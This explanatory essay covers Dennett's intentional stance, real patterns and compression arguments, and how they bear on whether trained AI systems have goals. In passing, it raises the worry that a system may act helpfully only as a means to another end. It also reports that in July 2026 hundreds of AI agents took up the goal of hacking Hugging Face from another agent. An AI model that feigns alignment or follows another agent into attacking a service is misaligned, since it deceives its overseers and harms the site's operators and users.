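# The intentional stance and whether AI systems really have goals

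## What does it mean to ask whether an AI system really has goals?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) introduced the idea in 1971, using a chess-playing computer as the example. He later argued that if people can reliably predict a system's behaviour in this way, then the system has beliefs and desires, and nobody needs to find a further fact inside it before saying so. Critics have disputed the claim ever since. It now also matters in practice, because companies build AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and the people who work with these systems want to know what goals, if any, the systems have.

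A delivery drone that learned to fly by practice might go around a crane blocking its usual route, fly to new addresses as readily as old ones, and leave with more charge in its battery on windy days. A neighbour who watched it for a week would say that it wants to deliver parcels to people's doors, and would predict its flights quite well on that basis. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, illustrates the stakes with a similar drone, which can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. If the drone has a friendly goal but a bad map, it may set the pizza down on a highway.

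On one view, realism about inner states, whether the drone wants anything depends on what its software contains. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a goal, such as running the Boston marathon, as a mental state that steers behaviour towards actions likely to achieve it and away from others. If the drone has no such state, the neighbour is mistaken, however good the predictions. AI safety researchers have their own reason to lean towards this view, because a system might behave helpfully only as a means to some other end. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore treats good behaviour as a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable.

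The rival answer is interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system that people can interpret well as having them. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) contrasted this view with realism. For a realist, asking whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge is like asking whether someone has caught a virus, because there is an objective internal fact about which observers make more or less educated guesses. For an interpretationist, it is more like asking whether someone has style or talent, where a sensible reply begins with "it depends what you're interested in". Dennett thought it was a mistake to choose between the two. He held that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can discern it only by adopting a certain predictive strategy and confirm it only by seeing how well that strategy does.

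### How a trained system comes by its behaviour

An ordinary program follows steps that someone wrote down, but nobody wrote down how the drone should fly round a crane. Its software is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, and training adjusts those settings until the outputs score well. In reinforcement learning, the form of training that suits a drone, the score is a reward, a number that rates an action or a whole flight. Leaving a parcel on the doorstep earns a high reward, and a collision earns a low one. Training adjusts the settings slightly so that actions that earned high reward become more likely. The result is a policy, which is a rule, possibly involving chance, for choosing an action in each situation.

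A utility function resembles a reward but serves a different purpose. It assigns each outcome a number expressing how much an agent favours it. Decision theorists describe a rational agent as one that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. Reward is used in training, whereas a utility function is part of someone's description of the finished system, and that description may be wrong. *Making the “stance” explicit*, a short essay on how people explain AI behaviour, draws on the researcher Alex Turner to warn against confusing the two. Training may favour policies that earn high reward, but it does not follow that the resulting system has reward as its goal, or has any goal at all.

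The training distribution is the range of situations a system is trained on and how often each occurs. Distribution shift is a change from the situations in training or testing to different ones. Levine's example is a tool that proves mathematical inequalities. If zero denominators and cases of exact equality were rare in the proofs it was trained on, the tool will be unreliable on them. Its makers may not notice, because the problems they hold back for testing can reuse the same few forms as the training problems.

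A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a large body of text. Developers usually train it further to hold conversations and follow instructions. The first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, but their successors, called AI agents, browse the web, write and run code, and work through long projects. Levine thinks the old, reflexive objection that software cannot have goals, and that the goal belongs to the human operator, is right for calculators and compilers but works poorly for agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and they got that goal from another AI agent, not from a human. Dennett's account is an attempt to explain when statements like this, which attribute goals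 to a system, are true.

### One chess computer, three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In principle, one could trace the electrical energy from the keys through every circuit to the typed reply. Dennett thought this pointless for a working machine because there are far too many relevant variables. People mostly reserve this stance for breakdowns that one easily found fact explains, such as the computer being full of flood water or not being plugged in.

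The design stance predicts a system's behavior from what its parts are built, trained or selected to do. An opponent with a copy of a game-playing program could work out its next move by following the instructions by hand, without knowing what the circuits are made of. The prediction holds as long as nothing breaks. *True Believers* gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires physics.

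By 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent could still hope to predict a program's move by taking the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and the computer's information about the board. This lets the opponent ignore the circuits and code, but it requires another assumption. Predicting from the design stance assumes that the machine works as designed, and predicting from the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. An intentional prediction can therefore fail even when the machine works perfectly, for example if its program is weak in endgames.

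The same person can consistently take the intentional stance while playing against the machine, the design stance while improving it, and the physical stance while repairing it. The three stances also apply to neural networks. *Making the “stance” explicit* defines a structural explanation of an output as one that cites which neurons fired, and a design explanation as one that cites what the network was made to do. On this reading, the remark "GPT is just a text predictor" correctly describes OpenAI's family of language models from the design stance, but implies, without argument, that no other description is worth having. The intentional stance can be more useful for some mental states than for others. The essay's author finds it very useful to model base models, which have had only the text-prediction stage of training, as having beliefs, but finds little use in modelling them as having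 goals.

### How the intentional stance yields a prediction

Dennett set out the procedure in four steps. The predictor first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The predictor works out what desires it ought to have in the same way, and finally predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. To work out what the object ought to believe and want, the predictor asks what a sensible agent in its position would, and can do this without looking inside the object.

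The working rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A party guest will know who was there but not the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, which was in plain view but didn't matter to the guest. The rule credits people with slightly too much, since they forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs, which need a separate explanation. Dennett observed that such an explanation consists mainly of true beliefs. Someone who falsely believes a rumour may correctly believe that Jones passed it on, that Jones is clever, and that Jones had no wish to deceive. Dennett guessed that, if beliefs could be counted, less than a tenth of a person's would fall outside the rule.

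The predictor starts by attributing basic desires to the system, such as survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, then adds desires for whatever the system believes is a good means to these. Speech allows much more specific attributions. Nobody could attribute to a creature that can't speak the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy. Dennett warned that speech also distorts, because people often have to state their desires more exactly than they felt them. An observer who forgets this can come to think of beliefs and desires as sentences stored in the head. The predictor also assumes at first that the system is perfectly rational, and revises this downward as the system makes mistakes.

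Dennett's 1971 paper illustrates these steps with a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way it will go without knowing about maze experiments or that mouse's past. The prediction requires both a belief (the cat is to the left and the cheese to the right) and two desires (to eat and to avoid peril). The same run to the right would also fit a mouse that liked cats and had mistaken the cheese for one. Dennett accepted this circularity and named three things that constrain the attributions: the creature's evident needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

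A trained network has regularities in its behaviour, and training stands in for natural selection, but an observer can't assume it has any counterpart to hunger or fear. The obvious substitute is the objective its developers trained it on. However, a system's goals can differ from what it was rewarded for, so this objective is only a first guess.

The intentional stance rarely lets us predict a single exact action. A typical chess position offers many legal moves, perhaps half a dozen of them reasonable, and the stance lets us narrow the opponent's likely moves to those. We cannot use it to forecast a trader's exact purchases, but we may be able to predict confidently that the trader will not buy utilities today. Dennett considered this coarseness a strength. Because the predictions ignore how the agent carries out an action, we can chain them together over long stretches of events whose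 physical details nobody could follow.

### Lecterns and thermostats

In *True Believers*, Dennett went beyond describing a useful method and claimed that any system whose behavior the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. Whether the stance works on a given class of things is an empirical matter, which he illustrated with astrology. An "astrological system" would be a person whose life one could predict from the date and hour of birth, and so far as anyone knows there are none. The intentional stance, by contrast, works on people almost all the time, on most other mammals most of the time, and to some extent on birds, fish, insects and even clams.

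The danger of the intentional stance is that it works on everything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is. Dennett disqualified the lectern because treating it this way added nothing to what the audience could already predict. He had chosen the beliefs and desires to fit what everyone knew the lectern would do.

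A thermostat is harder to dismiss, since it does respond to its surroundings. Dennett thought it too generous to credit a thermostat with even half a dozen beliefs (that the room is too cold, that the boiler is off) and fewer desires, because it has no concept of heat or of boilers. The same control mechanism, wired to different inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its own organisation supports at most a belief that some A is too F or too G, where the letters stand for nothing in particular. The belief is about a particular boiler only because the mechanism is wired to that boiler.

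Dennett then asked his audience to enrich the device a little at a time. It could recognise huddled, shivering people by sight, hear from someone that the room is cold, and know enough geography to conclude that if it is in Winnipeg in December it is probably somewhere cold. It could also choose the boiler fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition requires more internal structure and gives the belief-like states more roles, both as conclusions from other states and as premises for further ones. Each also leaves fewer other jobs the device could do unchanged. The simple thermostat would never register a transfer to a water tank, but the enriched one would detect that its surroundings had changed and go into a different state. Eventually only one interpretation of its states remains in practice, though others always remain possible in principle,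 and at that point Dennett was willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

He found no magic moment along this path. A person differs from a thermostat in degree, although the difference is so great that we can learn very little about how a complicated intentional system is organised by understanding a simple one. The argument also explains how a purely behavioural criterion can still constrain a system's internal organisation. No simple mechanism could produce the enriched thermostat's behaviour, so a system that passes the test over a wide enough range of conditions must have a rich internal organisation, whatever form that takes.

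Dennett saw having goals as a matter of degree, but other philosophers want a sharp boundary. Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, proposed the unity condition, under which a system genuinely pursues a goal only if a single account in terms of that goal covers some class of its behaviour and no single mechanical generalisation does. A simple thermostat would fail, because a single statement about temperature and a switch covers everything it does. A mouse is much more likely to pass, because it may reach cheese by running, climbing or gnawing.

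*AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports a related distinction between pure interpretationism, which makes interpretability sufficient for having beliefs, and supplemented interpretationism, which adds background conditions. The paper counts Dennett as a supplemented interpretationist because he requires that talk of beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. That condition excludes thermometers, and Dennett's treatment of the lectern suggests the same condition. But *True Believers* doesn't fit this summary neatly. Engineers understand a thermostat completely without any talk of belief, while a less mechanical person finds such talk handy. If the test were whether the intentional stance works better than the alternatives for whoever is using it, the thermostat would be a believer for one observer and not for another, a result Dennett called intolerable.

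### What the Martians miss

The difficulty grows when the cleverer observer looks at people, as in an example Dennett took from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians find human beings as simple as engineers find thermostats. They can track the subatomic particles that make up Wall Street and calculate, days ahead, what ink marks will appear on the tape of closing prices. They use neither the intentional stance nor the design stance. If having beliefs means being a system that an observer must treat as having them, then relative to the Martians, nobody on Earth believes anything.

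Dennett replied that these Martians would be missing something objective. They could watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone and every vibration of the vocal cords. But indefinitely many other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who does not see that these movements are interchangeable in this way has missed a real pattern, a term Dennett later tied to how briefly one can describe a set of data.

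An imagined prediction contest shows how useful the pattern is. A Martian and an Earthling observe Mrs Gardner answering the telephone in her kitchen. She says hello to her husband, repeats that he will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after computing every turn and near collision along the way. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, because the Earthling knew nothing about those events. The pattern the Earthling used does not depend on them, since the husband would have taken another road if one had been closed.

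Dennett noticed a flaw in his own story. A Martian who makes a bet with an Earthling is already treating that Earthling as something with beliefs and a wish to win. He used the flaw to argue that beings that observe, predict and communicate view themselves as intentional systems, so they must have the concepts of belief and desire, even if they don't apply them to humans. He concluded that, for an observer, "the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", while the facts about how well it would work are objective. The Martians don't need the stance, but it would succeed if they tried it, and on Dennett's account that is what makes people believers.

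It follows that a true believer is "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". Having a particular belief means being such a system and having that belief appear in the most predictive interpretation of one's behaviour. The same applies to goals, so the drone has the goal of delivering parcels if the interpretation that best predicts its flights includes that goal.

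### Why "but does it really?" has nothing left to ask about

Dennett gave two different reasons, ten years apart, for setting aside the further question of whether the system really has the goal. In 1971 he defined intentional systems as those one can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, without claiming that they really have any. The predictions are the same whether one calls the ascribed items beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", so a sceptic can accept the definition and still think that chess computers have no beliefs. By 1981 Dennett had ruled out that position by identifying being a believer with being predictable in the right way. He called the attempt to sort the real believers from the merely convenient cases a Sisyphean labour. On this view, once an observer knows how well the stance works on a system and which interpretation works best, there is no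 further fact about whether the system really has the goal.

The second reason needs an argument for the identification itself, and readers disagree on this point. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stephen Stich compares Dennett's project to Church's thesis in mathematics, which identifies the loose idea of an effective procedure with the exact idea of what a Turing machine can compute. Nobody can prove such a thesis, but mathematicians accept it because the exact notion applies to the same cases as the loose one and is more useful. Stich doubts that Dennett's replacement for the everyday notion of belief fits nearly as well.

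In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) keeps Dennett's test but rejects the idea that passing it is all there is to being an agent. For List, success with the intentional stance is evidence that a system is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive without being the ability itself. He argues that physicists similarly infer that gravity exists from the success of explanations that cite it. On this view, it makes sense to ask whether a system really has a goal, and people have good grounds for answering yes if they can explain the system well only from the intentional stance. The two philosophers would agree about most actual machines, but they would disagree about whether a system could behave in every respect like an agent without being one, which List allows and Dennett denies.

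Dennett comes closer to dissolving the question than to answering it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known 2008 essay *Dissolving the Question* explains the difference using the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One can answer yes or no and defend the answer, or refute the question by pointing out that both sides expect exactly the same things to happen in the forest. Yudkowsky thinks the refutation is correct but incomplete, because someone can follow it and still feel that something is left to know. Dissolving the question means explaining, step by step, how a human mind produces that feeling. He suggests that the mind represents a category such as "sound" with a central node, a useful shortcut that can seem to lack a value even after every observable property has been settled. He considers the question dissolved when it no longer feels open.

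By this standard, *True Believers* gives only a partial answer. It argues that there is nothing more to know about the drone, but it does not explain why so many people who accept that the predictions work still want to ask whether it really has goals.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay Jack Koch posted on LessWrong in August 2021 under the username jbkjr, argues that the question seems puzzling because people contrast their own case with every other. They infer the desires of a dog or a program from outside but seem to experience their own directly, so they suppose that real desires must be the kind experienced directly. Koch proposes that people also interpret their own desires. Some parts of a mind observe and summarise what other parts are doing, and a person's sense of having goals comes from those parts applying the intentional stance to the rest. If he is right, people also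 lack the kind of inner goal that the drone supposedly lacks. Dennett's criterion does not depend on this psychological conjecture, which Koch supports with introspection and some remarks on brain structure but no experiment.

The essay argues that researchers should stop debating whether future AI systems "will be agents" and instead discuss how far it makes sense to treat a given system as one, based on the information they have. Koch imagines a later GPT model that behaves very much like an agent when given the right prompt. If nobody can explain that behaviour as well by its training on text or by tracing its neurons as by treating it as an agent, Koch holds that the model with that prompt really is an agent. The claim covers the model and the prompt together, so the same network may be an agent in one conversation and not in another.

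Koch takes the Martians to show that being an agent is partly relative to the observer. He says that a system stops looking like an agent to someone who understands its mechanics perfectly. This is close to Dennett's 1971 paper, in which a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for predicting it. But Dennett told the Martian story in 1981 to resist that conclusion. The difference matters for AI because researchers are steadily learning more about how the networks work inside. If Koch is right, this progress could make a system less of an agent without changing anything it does. Dennett's later view implies that the system would be no less an agent, because the pattern in its behaviour would still be there for anyone who looked.

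The mechanics matter in both versions. Koch holds that people ultimately care about how a system's behaviour affects the world, and that knowing the mechanism is the best guide to how the system will act on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the case for expecting danger from AI rests on such inputs, and that the intentional stance alone gives no reason to expect a pattern to continue on them.

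## When is a pattern in behaviour real?

The Martians in Dennett's story miss a real pattern in human behaviour, but *True Believers* gives no general test for telling real patterns from those an observer has read into the data. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) supplies one. In it, Dennett defends a middle position against philosophers who thought that beliefs must be either real, like viruses, or unreal, like banshees.

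Dennett had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and two critics objected for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, while Fred Dretske thought they were plainly real. Dennett replied by inventing "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. This point is as well defined as the Earth's centre of gravity, but it has no use. Physicists take centres of gravity seriously because they help to predict and explain how things move. Beliefs and goals might deserve to be taken seriously for the same reason, and Dennett looked for a case simple enough to show what that would involve.

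### Nine hundred dots

In "Real Patterns", Daniel Dennett printed six small pictures, or frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row a program put ten black dots, then ten white, then ten black, and so on, which made five black bars. It then gave some dots the wrong colour at random. One frame came out almost perfect, two had 25% noise, and in the worst nobody could see any bars.

Someone sending one of these frames to a friend can always list every dot, which takes 900 bits, one per dot. A clear frame can be described in a shorter message, such as "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white, with the following exceptions". Dennett borrowed a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who held that a series is random if no description of it is much shorter than the series itself, and has a pattern otherwise. So a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter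 than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

Information theory gives the size of the saving. Let q be the chance that any given dot has the wrong colour. Reporting an event of probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so rare events cost more than common ones. At 10% noise, a wrong dot costs 3.32 bits and a right one only 0.15. The average cost per dot is the entropy:

H(q) = q·log₂(1/q) + (1 − q)·log₂(1/(1 − q))

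If the noise is truly random, no code can do better than this on average. The sender therefore needs about 900·H(q) bits to tell someone who already knows about the bars which dots are wrong.

| Noise, q | H(q) | 900·H(q) | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 0.811 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 900 | 0 |

The sender also has to describe the bar pattern, which takes a small, fixed number of bits. At 25% noise these bits matter, because a sentence of ordinary computer text, at eight bits a character, would use up the 170-bit saving after 21 characters. A more compact code would not use it all. With a million dots, the saving at the same noise level is about 189,000 bits, so the bits needed to describe the bars hardly matter.

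At 10% noise, listing the position of each exception saves nothing. Picking out one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so the ninety exceptions would take 900 bits, the same as recording every dot. A better code needs less than half that. The bars are in the frame even for someone who knows only the first code, which is the point of the phrase "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

At 50% noise, knowing about the bars doesn't help anyone guess the colour of a dot. The same program printed this frame and the clearer ones, but Dennett thought "indiscernible pattern" was close to a contradiction. By his test, a frame doesn't contain a pattern just because of how it was produced.

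Ordinary compression software shows the same gradual loss. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse compressed six increasingly noisy checkerboard images, reproduced in Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* From 65 KB each, the clean image shrank to 1 KB and the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB, while the noisiest stayed at 65 KB.

A frame can have a pattern that its viewers fail to see. If someone converted one of the noisier frames into a string of hexadecimal digits, hardly anyone could tell it from a random string, though the data would be the same. Chess masters can remember a position from a real game at a glance but do much worse with randomly placed pieces, while novices find both equally hard. An observer's eyesight, training and interests affect what they notice, but not whether a shorter description exists.

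The same arithmetic applies to behaviour. Suppose the delivery drone makes 900 left or right turns in a week, with each direction equally likely overall. If an observer who knows the addresses can predict 90% of the turns correctly by assuming that the drone is heading for the address on its parcel, they can record the week's turns in about 422 bits instead of 900. By Dennett's test, the goal describes a real pattern in the flights.

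### From cells to a chess player

Dots on a page don't change, so Dennett moved on to the Game of Life, a game without players invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At each tick of time, every cell follows one rule, which depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next tick. Otherwise, it will be off. Anyone who takes the physical stance, applying this rule to the whole current grid, can predict every later state with certainty.

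Some arrangements of cells deserve names. A square of four never changes, and three in a row flip between horizontal and vertical. A glider is a group of five that changes shape and, after four ticks, reappears one cell further along a diagonal. An eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. The cells themselves never move, but an observer who thinks in terms of gliders can follow things that move and last.

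This makes prediction take much less computation. After 400 ticks, a glider will have moved 100 cells diagonally. Getting the same answer from the rule would mean applying it about 10,000 times, to the 25 or so cells around the glider at every tick. However, the shortcut can be wrong if debris hits the glider on its way, a risk the longer calculation avoids.

Mathematicians have proved that gliders and eaters can also be used to build a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and the machine would look like a hazy galaxy from far enough away to see it whole.

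Now suppose the machine is running a chess program that plays against itself. An observer who realises this can ignore the gliders and predict what the program will do next by thinking about symbols and machine states. The observer can do this more easily by ignoring those too and looking for white's best move. This requires some knowledge of chess and the position on the board, which fits in about 256 bits at four bits a square. Predicting the move from the physical stance means following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, which takes roughly a billion billion applications of the rule.

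In the Game of Life, debris can spoil any prediction made above the level of the cells. A prediction from the intentional stance can also fail because the program misses the best move. Dennett thought that accepting these risks for easier predictions was just as worthwhile outside the Game of Life. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick comes flying, but nobody could do it by tracing photons to the eye and neurotransmitters to the muscles.

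The chess observer needs far less information than someone who follows the cells, and also does far less calculation. The dot-frame test measures only the length of a description. In the Game of Life, however, the rule and the starting grid already determine everything that will happen, so describing patterns as a glider or a chess player mainly reduces how much the observer has to calculate.

Physicists also give up detail for simpler descriptions. Wallace (2024) gives the example of a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*. Describing its atoms takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers for their positions and velocities, whereas fluid dynamics needs only a few smooth functions for quantities such as density, pressure and temperature. Wallace calls the fluid a pattern in the behaviour of the atoms, and considers it real because theories that include fluids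 predict and explain so much. Someone who dismissed the fluid as a convenient fiction would have to dismiss atoms too, since they are patterns in something deeper. If goals are similarly useful for prediction and explanation, their abstractness is no reason to deny that they are real.

In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman warns against relying too much on the Game of Life. The game has a single bottom level and a single kind of data, so the only way to find a glider is to look at the cells. Scientists accepted atoms and tectonic plates because several independent kinds of measurement agreed. By that standard, a goal that accounts for the drone's routes, its charging and its reaction to a blocked street has more support than one that accounts for its routes alone.

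### Two bettors who both get rich

An observer can often choose between patterns. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones sees simple bars and allows for a lot of noise. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he expects to be wrong only 5% of the time, but his calculations are much harder. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that if it were an illusion, he would have lost his money betting on it.

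Suppose Jones is wrong 25% of the time and Brown 5%, and both make even bets of a dollar. Jones makes an average of 50 cents a bet and Brown makes 90. But if Brown's calculations take twice as long, Jones can place two bets for each of Brown's and make a dollar in the same time. Brown does better at sending exact copies. Correcting his errors in a frame of 900 dots would take about 258 bits, against 730 for Jones's. Brown's total message is shorter unless his pattern takes over 472 more bits to describe than Jones's plain bars.

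Dennett concluded that both patterns are real. Which to use depends on how serious errors would be and how much time there is to calculate. For people, he thought, evolution and culture have mostly settled such choices, and scientists make them whenever they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. The neighbour's theory that the drone wants to deliver parcels may likewise describe a pattern as real as the one described by an engineer's more accurate theory, with twenty clauses about wind and battery charge.

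### Five views of belief

Dennett used the frames to place his own "mild realism" among the views of four other philosophers. Jerry Fodor, the strongest realist of them, thought that beliefs are things in the head and that the untidy pattern in people's behaviour comes from a cleaner one in the brain, written in a language of thought and overlaid with noise. The program produced the first six frames in the same way, by making perfect bars and then adding noise.

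Dennett printed more frames to show that order can arise differently. He scattered black dots most densely around five columns, with fewer on either side. He then repeatedly picked three vertically adjacent dots at random and gave all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step had drawn a bar. He thought selection could similarly lead a system to follow a wise rule that isn't written anywhere inside it, just as birds' wings conform to aerodynamic principles.

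Donald Davidson, like Dennett, looked for beliefs in patterns of behaviour. He thought two equally good interpretations of a person differ only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius. Dennett thought they could differ in substance, even about whether someone will kill herself, without any deeper fact to decide between them. This makes Dennett's realism milder than Davidson's.

Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the minds of the people who see it. On this view, people may just be talking each other into believing that they understand one another. Dennett replied that astrology also has devoted followers and an elaborate system, but nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns, only by selling them to others.

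Paul Churchland accepted that talk of beliefs predicts behaviour well, but he expected neuroscience to find a pattern that predicts it so much better that people would stop thinking beliefs exist. Dennett agreed that a description of the neurons would predict some behaviour that now looks like noise. He doubted that switching to it would be worthwhile, because a description nearly as long as a list of every detail is too cumbersome to use.

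Several readers of a draft took Dennett to mean that beliefs, as mere patterns, cause nothing. He replied with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by will understand it, and its meaning to them predicts the crowd better than its colour or lettering does. Changing what people believe changes what they do, and Dennett thought this was enough to make belief a cause. He left others to decide whether his view was a kind of realism.

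### Does every pattern pass?

The philosopher James McAllister thinks that calling a pattern "real" doesn't distinguish it from any other pattern. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) notes that one can write any set of data as the sum of any pattern and a remainder. Measurements of sea height, for example, contain a bulge of about twenty kilometres at the equator, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also contain a difference of about 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka, due to gravity, and one of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. A researcher studying one of these patterns treats the others as noise. Astronomers ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left on their records of starlight until Elizabeth Griffin used them to trace ozone levels through the twentieth century. McAllister argues that the world causes every part of the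 data, so every pattern is evidence of something and all patterns are real.

If the same were true of goals, the drone would have every goal anyone could name, each with its own amount of noise. Counting bits prevents this. Suppose someone picks an arbitrary arrangement of 900 dots and calls it the pattern in a frame. Stating the arrangement takes about 900 bits, and listing where the frame differs from it typically takes about 900 more, so the full description is about twice as long as the plain list. Very few frames have any pattern in Dennett's sense, because there are far fewer short descriptions than frames. Fewer than one frame in a thousand can have a description that saves more than ten bits.

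McAllister replies that how well a pattern compresses data depends on the noise, which may have nothing to do with whatever caused the pattern. The same structure in the world could produce a pattern that compresses the data from one experiment but, with different noise, fails to compress the data from the next. He concludes that compression cannot identify which patterns have causes in the world.

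He is right, and Dennett's own frames are an example, since one program made both the clearest and the least clear. But Dennett was asking whether a pattern is present in certain data, not what produced the data. His answer implies that the same system may show a goal in one body of behaviour and not in another, so anyone who ascribes a goal should state which conditions the ascription covers.

McAllister also rejects prediction as a test. If a pattern fits new data less well than old, he thinks we have merely learned that it is noisier than we supposed, and any limit on acceptable noise would be arbitrary. But betting provides at least one non-arbitrary limit, because Jones stops making money when he does no better than chance, however much noise he is willing to tolerate. This limit rules out some patterns but still allows a great many overlapping ones, which Dennett was happy to accept.

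### New cases and idle parts

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross built a general theory of what exists on Dennett's idea and made his test stricter. They require a real pattern to be projectible, meaning it must support calculations about cases nobody has yet observed. This rules out goal ascriptions that merely fit past behaviour. If the drone happened to turn north on its first ten rainy days, "it wants to go north in the rain" would shorten the log, but the pattern would count as real only if the ascription also predicted what the drone did on later rainy days. The condition does not specify how different the new cases must be from the old ones.

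Ladyman and Ross also wanted to exclude redundant patterns, which one could ignore without losing any information about the data because a simpler pattern already captures it. They measured simplicity by logical depth, the number of steps a computer needs to produce something from its shortest program. Logical depth reflects how much calculation is needed, and reducing calculation was the main saving in the Game of Life.

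Suñé and Martínez (2019), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, found a gap in this definition. They restated it using K(D), the length of the shortest program that outputs the data D, and K(D|P), the length of the shortest program that does so when it can use the pattern P as an input. P carries information about D if K(D|P) is smaller than K(D). On their reading, a pattern that carries information about D is real unless a simpler pattern can reproduce all of D.

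In their example, D consists of two copies of a random 600-megabyte string that has three 200-megabyte parts. K(D) is then about 600 megabytes. Someone who discovers only the first part has found a real pattern, since it reduces the information still needed to produce D to about 400 megabytes. But the first part with 200 megabytes of meaningless digits added to the end reduces it by exactly as much. No pattern simple enough to displace this padded version can reproduce all of D, so the padded version also qualifies as a real pattern.

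Suñé and Martínez repaired the definition by comparing patterns with each other. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is a simpler pattern P such that K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P), meaning that adding Q to P does not make the description of D any shorter. The padded string is dispensable because the unpadded one is simpler and contains just as much information about D.

This repair reduces "the drone wants to deliver parcels and reveres the moon" to "the drone wants to deliver parcels", because adding the moon improves no prediction. The lectern no longer counts as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world, since "it stays where it is" is shorter and predicts as much. A simple thermostat's goal may not count either, for the same reason. A person's goals still count, because a full physical description of the person is far more complicated than the goals are. Koch thought that a system looks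 less like an agent once someone understands its mechanics. Under this definition, the mechanics matter only if they are simpler than the goal, whether or not anyone understands them. Jones's and Brown's patterns both still count, since Jones's is simpler and Brown's adds information.

Whether a pattern counts as real under this definition depends on the data chosen. Anyone can make a random string count as real by writing it out twice and calling the result a dataset, as Suñé and Martínez point out, so the data must come from real research. A developer could likewise make almost any goal look real by choosing tests in which a system can do little else.

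### The cost of the interpretation

Describing a system by its goals also requires a code-book listing which physical events count as each action or belief. In the Game of Life, an observer can identify the chess player only after deciding which configurations of cells stand for which moves. Dennett mentioned this code-book but set no limit on its length. With a long enough code-book, an observer could describe a rock as playing chess by pairing its successive states with the moves of any famous game.

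Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* (2021) argues that a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can compute the interpretation. A code-book that interprets a rock as playing chess has to list every pairing separately, so it grows with the game, whereas a chess computer needs one code-book for all its games. In an extract reproduced by Geometry Matters, Millhouse explains that an interpretation tends to be simple when the physical states that count as the same are alike and differ from those that count as something else. The Santa Fe Institute, where he was a fellow, illustrated the danger of over-interpretation with a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that matched thinking about other people's perspectives. The researchers meant the result as a warning against reading too much into such data.

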